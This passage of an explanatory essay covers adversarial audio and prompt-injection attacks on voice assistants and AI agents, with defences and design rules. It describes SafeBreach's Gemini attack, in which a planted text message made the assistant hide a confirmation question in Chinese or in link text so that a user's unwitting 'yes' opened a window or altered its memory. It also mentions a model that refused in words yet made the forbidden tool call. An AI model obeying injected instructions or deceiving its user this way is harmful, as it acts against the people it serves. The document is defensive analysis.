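Chen and colleagues also sent audio files to three commercial models from Microsoft and Mistral, which misused a tool in 58%, 65% and 41% of trials. The researchers chose files that had already worked on a local model, so new files would succeed somewhat less often. The 41% result is the most interesting because they made those files on a smaller related model with the same audio encoder.

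These were laboratory tests in which files were sent straight to the models, without a loudspeaker or a finished product. An agent that summarises recordings normally receives files, so the lack of an over-the-air test matters less for it than for a smart speaker. The attacker also doesn't need to control the whole recording. Changing 30 seconds of a ten-minute clip made the smallest model fail to process the audio 89% of the time, although this is an easier goal than getting an agent to send an email.

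The defences tested were weak. Warning the model about such attacks, with examples, had little effect on most of the attacks. Asking the model to check its own answer caught 28% of attacks. WaveGuard, adapted to compare the model's output probabilities because there were no transcripts, did little better than guessing. A detector that examined the model's attention caught 93% of attacks, but only 69% after the attacker adapted. Adapting lowered the attack's success rate by at most ten percentage points.

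*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) reports success rates of 60% to 78% for attacks that use harmless-sounding audio against five models. The attacks are designed to extract harmful text that the models would normally refuse to write, which is a different problem from an agent acting against its user.

### Saying yes to a question nobody heard

Asking for confirmation stopped many of the emails in that experiment. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), a report by the security company SafeBreach on Google's voice assistant, describes how an attacker can get the confirmation too.

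The attacker sends the victim an ordinary text message that contains instructions for Gemini. When the victim, perhaps while driving, asks Gemini to read out new notifications, the instructions enter the conversation. Google had already guarded against instructions to open a window as soon as the user said "yes", and Gemini refused them every time.

But it did open the window if it had first asked "Do you want to open the window?" and the user had agreed. SafeBreach's researcher concluded that the safeguard compared the user's reply with the assistant's last output. He therefore needed Gemini to ask the question without the user taking it in, and found two ways to do that:

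- Gemini asks the question in Chinese, then asks in English whether that was all the user needed. An English speaker takes the Chinese for a glitch and answers the second question.
- Gemini puts the question into the text of a link, which appears on the screen but which the voice skips. Aloud, it says only that there was an error and asks whether the user is still there.

In both cases, the window opens when the user says "yes". SafeBreach used the same method to store false information in the assistant's long-term memory and to schedule a daily reading of the user's messages. In a related attack, SafeBreach made a phone join a Zoom call and stream video.

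The right person said "yes" to the right device, and the system transcribed it correctly. In Wang and colleagues' notation, $\hat s$ and $\hat d$ were correct, but the system linked the "yes" to a different operation $u$ from the one the user meant. A lower WER or a better check of the speaker's voice would not have helped.

These attacks were demonstrations. SafeBreach reported the flaw in August 2025, Google confirmed in November that improved filters had stopped the attacks, and SafeBreach published its report in June 2026.

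### What speech should be able to authorise

A small command vocabulary limits accidents. In *Reducing Controller Workload by Automatic Speech*, software predicted which instructions a controller might give and checked the recogniser's output against them. Correct recognition still ranged from 31% to 82% across controllers, but wrong commands fell to between 4.8% and 6.6%. Most errors became false rejections, which a controller can correct by hand.

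Limiting a recogniser to a short list of commands gives less protection against an attacker, because the command the attacker wants, such as "unlock", is usually on the list. A short list may even help the attacker. In the 2022 experiments on spoken digits, targeted attacks transferred more often when the recogniser had fewer words to choose from.

Speaker verification blocks commands from visitors and televisions if the device applies it to the whole command rather than just the wake phrase. The cloned voices show that it offers little protection against someone who has a short recording of the owner. It offers none when the owner gives the approval aloud, as in the Gemini attack.

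Spoken confirmation is worth requiring for actions that are hard to undo, but a bare "yes" is a poor form of it. The Gemini trick would have failed if the user had needed to say "open the window", because no one says that in reply to "are you there?" An attacker could still play the phrase through a loudspeaker, so requiring it protects better against user confusion than against injected speech.

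Confirming a command through a second channel is a stronger defence. If a HomePod doesn't recognise the voice asking it to send a message, the user can confirm the request on an iPhone with their face or a passcode. Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues say Apple also requires the phone to be nearby for many commands. This weaker check stops a thief who has taken the speaker away, but does little against a sound played in the owner's house, where the phone probably is. A second channel also makes voice control less useful, because a person who is driving or can't use their hands may have no safe way to unlock a phone.

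The best protection is to limit what speech can do, because such limits hold however the false command arose. Lynk & Co's rule about headlights would work equally well against a misheard word, a cloned voice or a laser. The limits have to be enforced outside the language model. Wang and colleagues cite work in which a model refused a harmful request in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. They also describe RoboGuard, which checks a robot's planned actions against formal safety rules before the motors move. Such controls rarely take into account who spoke or whether that person was addressing the system, so the limits must be strict enough to be safe for anyone's voice.

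That suggests a rule for designers. A voice command alone can be enough to play music, turn on a lamp or lock a door. Unlocking a door, spending money, sending private data or turning off a safety system should require confirmation through a second channel or be unavailable by voice.

### Do attackers do this?

Television advertisements have set off voice assistants, triggering purchase requests on Amazon's devices. In April 2017, Burger King deliberately ended a commercial with an actor asking Google's assistant about the Whopper, and speakers in people's homes answered. Neither case involved adversarial sound, but both show that one recording can reach many homes.

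The other cases are demonstrations or accidents. SafeBreach describes no victims, and OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes only actions the flaw could have led to. The researchers who used lasers have seen no sign of malicious use, and the Lynk & Co crash involved no attacker.

A lack of reported attacks on voice assistants is weaker evidence that they aren't happening than it would be for burglary. If an attack makes an assistant open a window, the owner will probably blame a glitch. The log will contain a normal command or "yes", so nobody can check for an attack unless the device kept the audio.

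As in medicine, one can object that attackers have easier methods, and for homes and cars this seems right. A burglar can break a window, and a fraudster can use a cloned voice on a person, who can transfer far more money than a smart speaker can. Someone attacking a voice-controlled device has to be nearby or get a sound played there, has to know roughly which device is listening, and gains little that breaking a window or making a phone call wouldn't provide.

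A software agent with access to email and payments is a much more valuable target than a voice-controlled lamp, and one altered recording can reach everyone who asks an assistant to summarise it, with no extra work for each victim. An attack that succeeds too rarely to be useful to a burglar could therefore still be profitable against agents. Wang and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested complete attacks that begin with speech and end in an action with real consequences, so nobody has a good estimate of how often such attacks would succeed against finished products.

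Attacking an agent with text is easier than hiding commands in audio. SafeBreach compromised Gemini with a text message, which requires no gradients, copy of the model or loudspeaker. A criminal who wants to hijack an agent will probably try text first, and switch to audio when companies filter text well but don't check recordings.
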